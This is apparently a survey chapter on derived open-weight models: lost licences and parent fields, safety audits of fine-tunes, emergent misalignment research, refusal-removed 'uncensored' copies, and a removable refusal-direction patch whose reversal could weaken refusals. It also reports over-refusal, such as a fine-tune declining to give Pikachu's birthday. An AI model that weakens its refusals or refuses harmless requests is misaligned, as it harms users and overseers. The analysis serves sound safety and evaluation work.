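Some developers forbid certain uses of their models, such as surveillance or medical decisions. A team that builds on a derived model needs to know these restrictions, both to comply with them and because they may show which uses the original developer considered risky.

Chae and colleagues found an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses, for 106 of the 500 models (21.2%). They didn't count the Qwen models, another 19.2% of the sample, because Alibaba publishes its usage policy on its website but doesn't mention it in the cards or licences. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights to use and modify the model. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence doesn't legally allow a separate list of forbidden uses, so even a developer who finds Alibaba's policy may not be bound by it.

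Restrictions that do appear in a model's licence are often missing from the licences of software that uses the model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched public GitHub projects for the names of popular models and analysed each program to confirm that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it. In 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project, the project's licence conflicted with the model's. In 85% of these conflicts, a project with a permissive licence, such as MIT, used a model with an AI-specific licence, such as Meta's Llama licence.

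The 35.5% depends heavily on the rules for what counts as a conflict. With the European Commission's compatibility table, which wasn't designed for AI licences, the figure falls to 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues added rules, including one that requires an application to pass on an AI licence's terms even if its own code has a different licence. The study gives good evidence that the terms are missing where the next developer would look for them, but it doesn't show that all 128,568 conflicting links break a licence. Many projects don't contain the model and only download it when they run, and putting an MIT licence on the code doesn't change the licence on the weights.

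*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It found that permissive licences carried through from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every type of licence with stronger obligations did so in fewer than 7%. AI-specific licences passed from model to application in 4.2% of cases. The earlier study found 0.4%, but it used a different sample, so the difference isn't evidence of improvement.

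StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence of this kind. Of the 321 applications that used it and had an identifiable licence, 314 had a different kind. A developer who reuses part of one of those applications sees a licence, usually a permissive one, that doesn't show that StarCoder's creators ruled out certain uses. The chains in this study include only models whose uploaders declared their training data, and Jewitt and colleagues say they can't tell whether those uploaders are more or less careful than others.

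An application team therefore can't rely only on the licence on the model's own page. The team can check the licence of each declared ancestor in minutes when the pages link to them, but without those links it can't rule out that a restriction has been lost.

### Why uploaders leave fields blank

Good documentation takes time, and the person who writes it gets little of the benefit. Chen and colleagues interviewed two industrial developers and one academic. The developers supported better records of how models are made, but stressed the extra work of writing detailed training recipes and component lists, and said that any such practice had to be cost-effective. Three interviews can't show how common this view is, and the study didn't measure time pressure directly. Still, time pressure is a plausible reason for gaps in documentation on a site that gained about 27,000 models a week in the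 spring of 2025, many of them probably experiments that their uploaders never expected a company to use.

Software already writes some model cards. The automatically generated cards that Laufer and colleagues counted belong to fine-tuned models and adapters, not to merges or quantised copies, which suggests that training programs produce them. These programs could also record the parent model, which they have to load anyway, but the uploader would still need to explain what the fine-tuning was meant to achieve.

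The form causes other gaps. None of the site's four relations (fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised copy) fits a model that has only been converted to another file format. One such conversion, mlx-community's Qwen3-0.6B, was labelled a fine-tune, so a reader would wrongly conclude that someone had deliberately changed its behaviour. There is also no relation for pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, or for distillation, which produced the small DeepSeek models whose parentage is easy to confuse. In these cases, uploaders must either choose a wrong label or leave the field empty. Chen and colleagues recommend that Hugging Face add the missing relations.

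The site's design also seems to affect licences. The MIT and Apache licences require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text and keep existing copyright notices. Jewitt and colleagues found both a licence text and a copyright notice in only 3.2% of 4,077 models with a permissive label, compared with 74.2% of the applications on GitHub. Fifteen of the best-known organisations on Hugging Face included both in just 7 of their 462 models and datasets, so carelessness among hobbyists can't be the main reason. Developers on GitHub by convention put a licence file in the main folder, whereas most on Hugging Face only pick a licence in the card's metadata.

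### A safety card with a heritage section

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card to fill these gaps. It covers the model's origin and safety training, how the model responded to specific kinds of misuse, and what nobody has tested. They make benchmark scores optional but strongly recommend the section on origin, which they call "heritage", even if the parent model is proprietary.

The heritage section covers the parent model and its exact version, whether the developer continued the pretraining and on how many tokens, and whether and how anyone merged models. Cursor would have had to name Kimi K2.5 in the first line. A separate part lists models that influenced the new one without contributing weights, for instance by generating its training text or grading its answers. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek would list Qwen 3 as the parent and its own large R1 in the separate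 part, so readers would know which of the two models supplied the weights.

The card also deals with copied safety claims. It states that its results apply only to the release it describes. Anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card. They may refer to the parent's card but not copy it word for word, and they should repeat the safety tests after a significant change. One checkbox records whether the developer compared the new model's safety with its parent's. This would help application teams, because a developer who has both models can compare them more easily than each user can.

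The template is voluntary and runs to several pages, so uploaders who now leave a single field blank are unlikely to complete it. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure forms often fail to inform consumers, but argue that developers who download models are better able to use the information. They also concede that companies may describe their own models too favourably, and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting site. Large developers could probably complete the card with little extra work. A short version listing the parent model, the data and the aim of the training would be more realistic for a hobbyist's fine-tune.

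The template has an open line for the base model but no box for "none", so a developer who trained a model from scratch might leave the line blank, and readers would again have to guess why. A required choice between "trained from scratch", "derived from" and "unknown" would remove the ambiguity, and Hugging Face could add the same choice to its existing form.

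## How safe public fine-tunes are compared with their parent models

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that training an instruct model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell tested popular fine-tunes from Hugging Face in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) and found that their rates of toxic output had changed in ways that were hard to predict. Tests published in 2026 cover more kinds of behaviour and also show changes in both directions.

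Hawkins and colleagues first fine-tuned six instruct models from Google, Meta and Microsoft themselves, training an adapter for each on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and responses. They gave the models 2,400 prompts, many chosen to provoke abuse, and used a classifier to count the toxic responses. The share of toxic responses rose in five of the six models, most sharply in Google's Gemma-2B, from 1.1% to 8.8%. It fell in Llama 2, from 6.3% to 5.8%.

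Of 12 fine-tunes published by third parties and tested for toxicity, eight were more toxic than their parents and four were less toxic, mostly by small amounts. Moxoff-Phi3Mini-ORPO, a Phi-3 fine-tune with nothing alarming in its name, produced toxic text 10% of the time, against 3.5% for its parent. A Gemma model whose refusals had been deliberately removed did so 0.8% of the time, against 0.6% for its parent. Its toxicity could stay low because a model can help with a crime in polite language, which a toxicity classifier won't flag. None of the 12 models came with safety test results.

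### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, and more than one may be right. Han and Takahashi (2026) review many of them in *Safety Direction Adapter*. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, such as "I can't help with that", so new training that changes how responses begin can remove much of the protection. Another is that refusals depend on a small part of the weights, and that the changes that improve performance on the new task partly conflict with those that preserve refusals. How much the protection weakens also seems to depend on how similar the new data is to the original safety data.

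Hawkins and colleagues suggest two further possibilities. If a model forgets its safety training, its toxicity should return towards its level before instruction tuning. If it instead learns its behaviour from the new data, different models trained on the same data should have similar toxicity rates. Their results fit the second possibility somewhat better. Gemma-2B's rate ended at 8.8%, well above the 5.0% of its pre-instruct version, which forgetting alone can't explain. The six models' rates also moved closer together, from between 0.6% and 6.3% before the training to between 5.8% and 8.8% after it. But all six were trained on one dataset, so this is only a hint.

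In one run reported in *Lost in Refusal* (2026), harmless multilingual training raised the share of Korean responses rated unsafe by 14.1 percentage points. Random changes of the same size, made in the same parts of the model, moved that share by only 0.3 points up or down, so the size of the change can't explain the rise by itself. In another experiment, a small multilingual model was trained to summarise news in one sentence. Its summaries improved, but the unsafe share in Korean still rose by 4.5 points. A team therefore can't assume that a model that does its new job well has kept its refusals.

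### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task starts to behave badly on subjects outside that training. Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident after training models on code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a comparison in which most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when the training presented the same code as material for a security course. The misbehaviour evidently depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

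*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have reproduced the effect across model families, sizes and training methods, even with rank-1 LoRA adapters. They still disagree about why it happens. The persona study found a pattern of internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and was common to bad training data from four unrelated fields. Suppressing this pattern throughout training cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. Editing the weights after training did not remove the problem.

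Two other studies also point to something already in the parent model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, small components that move information between tokens, by their link to the misbehaviour. Three of the top five were the same in every fine-tune it examined. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour varies from question to question, and that the parent's internal activity on a question helps predict how badly the fine-tuned model will respond.

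*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations rely on subjectively defined patterns and treat models too much like people, and argues that researchers should study how models ordinarily generalise from their training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect is. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the training responses. With the lengths evened out, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

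The persona experiments are the best evidence of a cause, because the misbehaviour disappeared when researchers suppressed the pattern and appeared when they added it. The effect could still depend on small details of the data. The measurements are less reliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work showing that scores shift substantially when different judges rate the same responses, and that the usual test doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

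An application team that doesn't know what data a fine-tune was trained on can't rule out the problem, and a test of only harmful requests could miss it. The tests of public fine-tunes below did not cover it, so they can't show how common it is on Hugging Face.

### The November 2026 audit

Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, compared public fine-tunes with instruct models from the same families. They started with 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four popular models with 1 to 2 billion weights. A keyword filter left 1,298, and a language model checked whether each model card described the task, method, dataset and any safety intentions or measures. Only 147 cards described safety intentions or measures. Han and Takahashi then hand-picked a varied group from the better-documented models, including some trained to be unsafe, and kept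 two of the four families. They chose four fine-tunes each of an 8-billion-weight Llama and a 27-billion-weight Qwen in the same way. Because they picked the models by hand, the averages are weak evidence about Hugging Face as a whole.

Each model was tested on 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total. About 60% of the prompts were used to build the repair described later, so the scores come from the other 40%, roughly 5,000 prompts. The benchmarks cover four areas: harmful requests and attempts to trick the model ("safety"), help with cyberattacks, unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better in all four areas.

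On the Llama-3.2-1B set, Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points, with individual results ranging from a 17.5-point loss to a 6.2-point gain. However, the 17.5-point loss comes from Meta's own pre-instruct Llama-3.2-1B, which is not a fine-tune of the instruct model. They included it partly to test their repair. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points and the largest is 14.2.

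| Instruct model | Fine-tunes | Average change in safety | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | −3.1 | −14.2 (Aegis) | +6.2 (Vikhr) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −13.5 (Sushi-Coder) | +18.5 (Qwen3-1.7B-FC) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −13.3 (LeetCoder) | +11.9 (Nemotron-Guard) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | −6.4 (Abliterated) | +1.6 (ReAligned) |

Of these 19 fine-tunes, 12 scored lower than the instruct model on safety and seven scored higher. The average changes are close to zero because large increases and decreases cancel out, so they are little help in judging a particular model. All 19 did worse on general knowledge and reasoning, although the audit measures this poorly for the smallest models. Meta's 1-billion-weight instruct model scored only 16.9.

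### When the comparison uses the wrong parent

Two of the seven Llama-3.2-1B fine-tunes don't descend from the instruct model either. The model card for Aegis, *Llama 3.2 1B Aegis SFT DPO*, names the pre-instruct Llama-3.2-1B as its parent, and the hosting company Featherless lists the same parent for a coding model in *llama 3.2 1b code instruct* (2025). The weights support this, because in the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, both models differ from the instruct model by 18.3%, the same as the pre-instruct model does. The other five differ from it by 0.9% to 3.8%.

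Compared with their actual parent, Aegis is 3.3 points safer and the coding model is 14.4 points safer. Their uploaders started from a model that had not been through the safety training in Meta's instruct model, so they had none of that training to remove. The five fine-tunes that do seem to descend from the instruct model are, on average, only 0.9 points less safe than it.

The 14.2-point gap between Aegis and Meta's instruct model reflects the model Aegis started from more than the effect of its extra training, but it still matters to a team choosing between the two. The team might easily expect Aegis to be safer because, according to its card, it was trained on 500 examples from an Nvidia content-safety dataset and focuses on "content safety and responsible AI responses".

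### High safety scores and unreliable judges

A model's safety score can also rise because the model refuses too much. All four Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes refused more harmless requests than their parent, and their scores on harmless requests fell by 20.1 points on average. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which its developer trained to use software tools, gained 18.5 points on safety and lost 29.7 on harmless requests. When asked for the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu, it replied that it could not provide that information. This model could be worse than its parent for a customer-service product.

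The scores are also less precise than they look. Three language models judged every response by choosing one of two labels, and the majority label counted. When Han and Takahashi checked the labels on responses from repaired models, all three judges had agreed only 22.4% of the time. Judges choosing at random would all agree 25% of the time. A fourth AI judge, used as an outside check, agreed with the majority on 79% of a sample from one safety benchmark but on only 52.5% of a sample from a cyberattack benchmark. The safety scores are therefore more trustworthy than the cyberattack scores, on which the 8-billion-weight fine-tunes lost 8.4 points on average.

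Some labels were clearly wrong. One 27-billion-parameter model, CodeForged, answered a harmful request with a long string of punctuation, and the majority counted this as a successful attack, so a broken model can look dangerous. Every model also ran with the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. Results might differ in a product with a different prompt.

### Does fine-tuning "amplify" risk?

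Chen and colleagues, who also audited the parent fields on Hugging Face, tested 75 pairs of parent and fine-tuned models with very high downloads. They measured how often each model summarised news articles unfaithfully (hallucination), complied with 520 harmful test cases (jailbreaks), and followed an instruction planted in text it was only meant to process (prompt injection). Each rate runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the median change from parent to fine-tune, with the reported range in brackets. A positive number means the fine-tune failed more often.

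| Kind of training | Pairs | Hallucination | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 19 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | +0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) |
| Adapters | 16 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that full fine-tuning "amplifies risks" is right for prompt injection, where the success rate rose in every case, by 16 to 36 percentage points. It is wrong for hallucination, which mostly fell. The median for jailbreaks also fell slightly, but at least one model became much easier to jailbreak, so the effect on jailbreaks is unpredictable.

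The rise in prompt injection may be a side effect of models getting better at following instructions, including planted ones. The three categories don't separate parents that were already instruct models from parents that weren't, so the figures can't show how much of the rise comes from this. Whatever the cause, a team whose product reads emails or web pages should test for prompt injection even if the model refuses harmful requests well.

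Chen and colleagues recommend adapters when safety is the priority, because the adapters in their sample changed little apart from some outliers on prompt injection. Other evidence suggests this is too optimistic. When Hawkins and colleagues trained adapters on Dolly, toxicity rose in five of six models. LeetCoder and Sushi-Coder, which both lost more than 13 points on safety in the November audit, were also trained with LoRA.

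The tests of quantised copies cover only four models, each at 8, 4 and 2 bits. At 8 and 4 bits, the rates mostly stayed close to the original's, especially for the two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Hallucination tended to rise as the number of bits fell, particularly in two very small models. The paper is inconsistent about jailbreaks at 2 bits. According to its introduction, they tend to increase, but the detailed results describe a sudden drop. If the drop is real, the model may just have been too damaged to carry out the request. This limited evidence suggests that a 4-bit copy of a medium-sized model will usually behave much like the original.

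Merges were less predictable. In eight groups, the merged model's failure rates were usually close to those of its best or worst parent and rarely near the parents' average. A merge could also resemble a different parent on each measure. A team therefore learns little about a merge by testing one parent, though testing all of them at least suggests how bad it might be.

### What the type of model can predict

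In the November audit, a fine-tune's purpose had no clear link to its change in safety. Coding came closest to a pattern, with all four coding fine-tunes scoring between 3 and 13.5 points below the instruct model on safety. This evidence is thin because one of them had a pre-instruct parent and another was the model that produced punctuation. Of the three models trained to call software functions, two lost 1.1 and 5.7 points and one gained 18.5.

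Even models deliberately made less restrictive weren't consistently less safe than their parents. One 8-billion-weight model with "Uncensored" in its name scored 3.8 points safer than its parent, perhaps because of the system prompt or the unreliable judges. Two models trained on what the audit calls harmful data changed by only about 3 points, one in each direction. Both refused a sample harmful request, so the data may have paired harmful requests with refusals.

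Medical fine-tunes are the best-tested specialised models, but the results conflict. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that on high-risk medical questions, the Llama-based model UltraMedical gave unsafe responses 59.6 percentage points more often than its parent, while another, Aloe-Beta, gave them 35.8 points less often than its parent. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models for controlling a care robot and found the reverse, with UltraMedical safer than its general-purpose counterpart and Aloe less safe. Across all the pairs of models it compared, medical training did not significantly improve safety.

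The two studies tested different things, so both could be right. The choice of parent model matters here too. The first study compared Aloe-Beta with a pre-instruct Llama and found that unsafe responses fell from 59.7% to 23.9%. That is a good result for the people who trained Aloe-Beta, and the study attributes it to the safety examples in their data. But it doesn't show that Aloe-Beta is safer than Meta's instruct model, which a hospital would probably consider as the alternative.

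Tests of medical models based on Qwen3 are more consistent. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, compared two II-Medical models with their parents. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-weight model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-weight one. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that another medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than its parent on every safety-related measure. Changing a patient's demographic details led to biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs of cases, against 6 of 40 for the parent. With so few cases, a difference that large could arise by chance roughly one time in ten, but the parent did better on the other measures too.

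A team therefore can't tell from labels such as "medical", "adapter" or "function calling" whether a fine-tune is safer than its parent, and the same fine-tune can be safer than its parent on one test and less safe on another. The team has to measure the safety of the model it plans to use, on requests that resemble its own. This matters even more for models unlike the ones in these studies. None of the tests above covers a legal fine-tune such as Harvey's Tenet. Hawkins and colleagues used small models from 2024 or earlier, and even II-Medical, with 32 billion weights, is only about a thirtieth the size of Composer 2.

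### A removable safety patch

Han and Takahashi ran their audit partly to test a repair for fine-tunes that refuse too little. The repair builds on earlier findings that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to a direction in its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. They run the instruct model on harmful and harmless prompts and record the activity just before it responds. At each layer, they subtract the average activity for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, then scale the difference to a length of 1 to get that layer's safety direction, v.

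The patch then changes a weight matrix W in the fine-tune to W + λv(vᵀW). This increases the part of the layer's output along v by the fraction λ and leaves the rest unchanged. For the small models, λ was 0.2, a 20% increase. The added term is an adapter with an inner dimension of 1, so a team can add it to any fine-tune from the same family and remove it without any training. Finding the directions for the small models took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

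The patch raised the average safety score in all four sets, by 8.5 points for Llama-3.2-1B, 3.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, 1.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.6 for Qwen3.5-27B. The Llama-3.2-1B average, which here includes the pre-instruct model, rose above the instruct model's own score. The patched models also refused more harmless requests in all four sets, and lost between 1.9 and 7.6 points for it. For the Qwen3.5-27B models, the losses slightly outweighed the gains when all four areas counted equally. Three of the small Llama models also got worse overall, including Vikhr, which had been safer than the instruct model before the patch.

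The safety gains depend heavily on the judges. When the judges' scores were taken separately, two of the three showed no gain for Llama-3.2-1B, and one showed a 22-point loss for Qwen3-1.7B. An earlier method, RESTA, raised safety by 5.9 points on the same small Llama models and slightly reduced unnecessary refusals. The new patch adds a much smaller set of weight changes and is easier to remove, but RESTA did equally well on the average of all four areas.

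Han and Takahashi found the directions using prompts from the same benchmarks as the test prompts, so the patch may work less well on other kinds of requests. They did not test it against attackers who adapt their prompts to the model. They also warn that someone could weaken refusals by reversing the patch's sign, and they plan to release the directions only after a misuse review.

Comparing safety directions can miss a drop in safety, so teams still need to test a model's responses. Sushi-Coder's direction was almost the same as its parent's, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, yet its safety score was 13.5 points lower. For high-risk uses, Han and Takahashi want teams to test a model both with and without the patch before releasing it. A team also has to know its model's family, because the Llama and Qwen directions that Han and Takahashi compared were almost unrelated. If the parent field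 is empty, the team won't know which patch to load.

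## Modified models repackaged under other accounts and names

A modified model often reaches its users as a compressed copy from a second account. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report from the AI security company 10a Labs, counted such copies for an extreme group of models, which hobbyists call "uncensored" because someone has deliberately removed their refusals.

### Three accounts make half of the copies

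10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It collected 17,727 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026 and used GPT-5, a language model, to classify them. GPT-5 rejected 30% as false matches. The remaining 12,360 included 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies; the rest were merges and datasets. Nobody checked the classifications by hand, so the counts are uncertain.

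That makes an average of about 2.4 copies per original. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original, while everyone else's originals average about 1.9 copies.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905 with a partly automated system that takes requests from the public. The third-largest made 364 and has converted more than 26,000 models in total, so its owner is very unlikely to have examined how each one behaves. A team may have good reason to trust such an account to convert files properly, but that isn't a reason to trust the models themselves.

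### What has changed since September 2025

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories under 1,303 accounts in an earlier count that ended on 9 September 2025. The count didn't separate originals from copies, but at least 53.5% of the repositories held files in GGUF, the format of the "Humanish" copy described earlier, so repackaging was already common. The label "uncensored" is usually accurate, since the 20 models tested complied with 80% of unsafe prompts on average, compared with 19% for five unmodified models.

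The rise from 8,608 to 12,360 repositories is a poor measure of growth because the two counts used different methods. Sokhansanj also searched for looser terms such as "roleplay" and "unlock", while 10a Labs excluded everything published before 2024 and included datasets. The monthly figures from 10a Labs are a better guide because they all come from one method. Uploaders published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the next four and a half months, when a new tool had automated the work. The slowdown in growth that Sokhansanj saw in mid-2025 therefore didn't last.

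The largest copier, mradermacher, also seems to have grown. Sokhansanj found 1,593 repositories under that account, just over half the number that 10a Labs found six months later, although a more thorough search may explain some of the increase. Chinese models were the source of only 1% of new repositories in early 2024, but have been the source of roughly half since the spring of 2025. A team with rules about a model's country of origin is therefore much more likely now to find a Chinese parent behind one of these copies.

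### Warnings and withdrawals don't follow the copies

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that produced modified models and 1,011 that redistributed them. Only 24% of the producers also redistributed.

Many parties can be involved in a single modified model, such as Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition. The French company Mistral trained the parent model. Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, commissioned the creator of the Dolphin model family to make a version without the refusals. Other accounts, including mradermacher and bartowski, then published 73 compressed copies. The name includes Mistral, Dolphin and Venice, but someone who doesn't know what Dolphin and Venice are known for couldn't tell from it that the refusals are gone.

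Each copy has its own page, written by whoever made the copy. If the producer's card contains a warning, downloaders of the copy will see it only if the copier repeated it, or linked to the producer's page and they followed the link. Information can get lost this way even if nobody impersonates the original developer. 10a Labs couldn't identify the original model family for 6.3% of the repositories, mostly because someone had repackaged a model under an invented name and left the parent out of the metadata.

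The true share of untraceable copies could be higher, because the search relied mainly on telltale keywords. It would probably have missed a copy stripped of all these words, unless the copy belonged to one of the 15 accounts that 10a Labs reviewed in full. Copies without these words are the most likely to mislead an application team, and neither study can show how many exist.

Withdrawing a model doesn't remove its copies. In April 2024, Microsoft deleted its model WizardLM 2 a few hours after releasing it because the researchers had missed a required toxicity test, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Several people who had already downloaded the model uploaded it again. At least a year later, Ollama still offered it, with 615,400 downloads and the description "State of the art large language model from Microsoft AI". A copy of the larger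 version on Hugging Face, Microsoft AI's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024), kept the launch announcement. A team that found either page could reasonably have assumed Microsoft still endorsed the model.

Accounts that redistribute models can also disappear. Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor, had published 936 compressed copies, but its profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs writes that copies of these models persist elsewhere, which is likely, but it doesn't give a second count to show how many survived. A team that had already downloaded one of Triangle104's files would still have the file but could no longer read the page that described it.

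It is harder to establish how often people download a copy instead of the original, because 10a Labs counted repositories, not downloads. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads and attributes only 10.1% of them to repositories labelled as compressed. That low share is weak evidence that most people use the originals, because Sokhansanj also attributes 21.5% of the downloads to mradermacher alone, an account that 10a Labs describes as a redistributor of compressed copies. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that many compressed copies had no label that the analysis could read. Neither study counts downloads from Ollama's own library.

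### What 1,643 applications show about awareness

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main code-sharing site, and found 1,643 public applications that integrate, recommend or default to a model that doesn't refuse requests. General chatbots make up 37% of these applications, and cybersecurity and document-processing tools make up 16% each. About 6% are for sexual role-play or stories, and the rest include coding assistants and specialised programs.

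The README files of 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin models power 30% of the applications. 10a Labs argues that this is mainly because Ollama's library includes them and a developer can load one with a single command. The timing fits this explanation, since the number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new models. But timing alone is weak evidence of a cause, and a README that mentions Ollama doesn't show which model users load.

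These figures show how far the models have spread, but not whether developers adopted them unknowingly. 10a Labs calls the removal of safeguards "a deliberate design choice rather than an incidental property" of the applications. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, and their developers presumably wanted a model that wouldn't refuse. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. That label describes what an application can do, not what its developer knew about the model, and 10a Labs doesn't report asking any developers.

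Most of the applications are also small. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, an average of seven each. More than a third of the stars belong to 109 applications built on one producer's models. Many of the others are probably personal projects that never had customers. The search wouldn't find a company's private code.

The roughly 260 document-processing tools are the hardest to interpret. A program that summarises invoices has no obvious need for a model without refusals. Some developers may have a good reason, since an ordinary instruct model might refuse to summarise a court file about a violent crime, and one refusal can interrupt an automated process. Others may have copied a model's name from a tutorial, or picked Dolphin because it was easy to install. The categories don't separate these cases, and they also include programs that only recommend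 such a model. Reading the projects' change histories and asking the developers would better explain why they chose these models.

It matters which explanation is right because these tools read text written by strangers. A model without refusals may be more likely to carry out a harmful instruction hidden in that text, though neither study tested this. A developer who chose the model deliberately can limit what the program can do with its output, but one who didn't know about the change has no reason to take that precaution.

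People who reuse an application may know less about its model than the person who wrote it. GitHub users had made about 1,800 forks (copies to build on) of the 1,643 applications. Someone who forks a document tool to change its interface also inherits its default model, perhaps without opening the settings file. About 110 of the projects mention Telegram, a messaging service where developers can offer a model as a chatbot, and people who chat with it may never see the model's name. A team that adopts an open-source application should therefore find the default model in the code and look it up, as it would a model it chose itself.

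Teams that rent a hosted model seem less likely to end up with one of these modified models by accident. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one such model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Venice.ai sells such models through its own service, but some have "uncensored" in the product name.

### The models behind the name DeepSeek-R1

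A new name can omit a model's parent even when nobody has removed the model's refusals. In January 2025, DeepSeek published six smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on text generated by the large R1. Each name included the model family, as in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Ollama's library shortens these names to `deepseek-r1` and a size.

| Name on Ollama | Model it loads | Parent model |
|---|---|---|
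| `deepseek-r1` or `deepseek-r1:8b` | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 8B Base |
| `deepseek-r1:1.5b` | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| `deepseek-r1:7b` | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| `deepseek-r1:14b` | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| `deepseek-r1:32b` | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| `deepseek-r1:70b` | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
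| `deepseek-r1:671b` | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base |

Someone who types `ollama run deepseek-r1` without a size gets a 5.2-gigabyte model with about 8 billion weights, according to Ollama's list of versions from about late 2025. The large R1 is 404 gigabytes, and users have to add `:671b` to get it. By around the end of 2025, Ollama had counted 74.1 million downloads under the `deepseek-r1` name, but it doesn't publish how many were of the default version.

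Ollama's page does identify the parent. The technical details list the architecture as `qwen3`, and the text further down includes the full name. However, the description at the top presents DeepSeek-R1 as a family whose performance approaches that of OpenAI's O3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a developer who copies the command from a tutorial may not open the page at all. The licence section is also out of date. It doesn't mention Qwen 3, and the only 8-billion-weight model it covers is the earlier one, derived from Llama 3.1. A reviewer could easily record the wrong parent and check the wrong licence.

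The parent model matters for safety as well. Of the six January models, only the largest started from an instruct model. The other five started from models without instruct training, as did the default version, which LM Studio (2025) describes as a further-trained Qwen3 8B Base. Any refusals in these models had to come mostly from DeepSeek's training examples, so a safety test of Qwen's instruct models or of the large R1 is weak evidence of their safety. The 14-billion-weight model was one of five unmodified models that Sokhansanj tested, and it complied with 39% of the unsafe prompts, while none of the other four exceeded 18%. This result covers one model and 50 prompts, so it doesn't show that the choice of parent caused the difference. But a team that assumed it was running R1 would have no reason to look for the problem.

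Other distributors label the same family more clearly. NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b* page includes the parent family, Llama, in its title, lists Meta's licence and displays "Built with Llama". LM Studio's *deepseek-r1* page uses the same short name as Ollama, but its description mentions Qwen3 and Llama.

Ollama also offers longer names that specify the release, the parent model and the level of compression. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*, recommends one of these, `deepseek-r1:8b-0528-qwen3-q8_0`. Willison added a correction to that post because the short name loads a 4-bit file, while the recommended name loads an 8-bit file of 8.9 gigabytes. A team that has already tested the model under the short name can load the exact same file by using the version ending in `q4_K_M`.

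## Lookalike, re-registered and poisoned repositories

A team that uses a model's full name can still get the wrong files if the account in that name doesn't belong to the publisher the team expects. Security researchers staged two such cases as demonstrations, and criminals appear to have carried out a third in May 2026.

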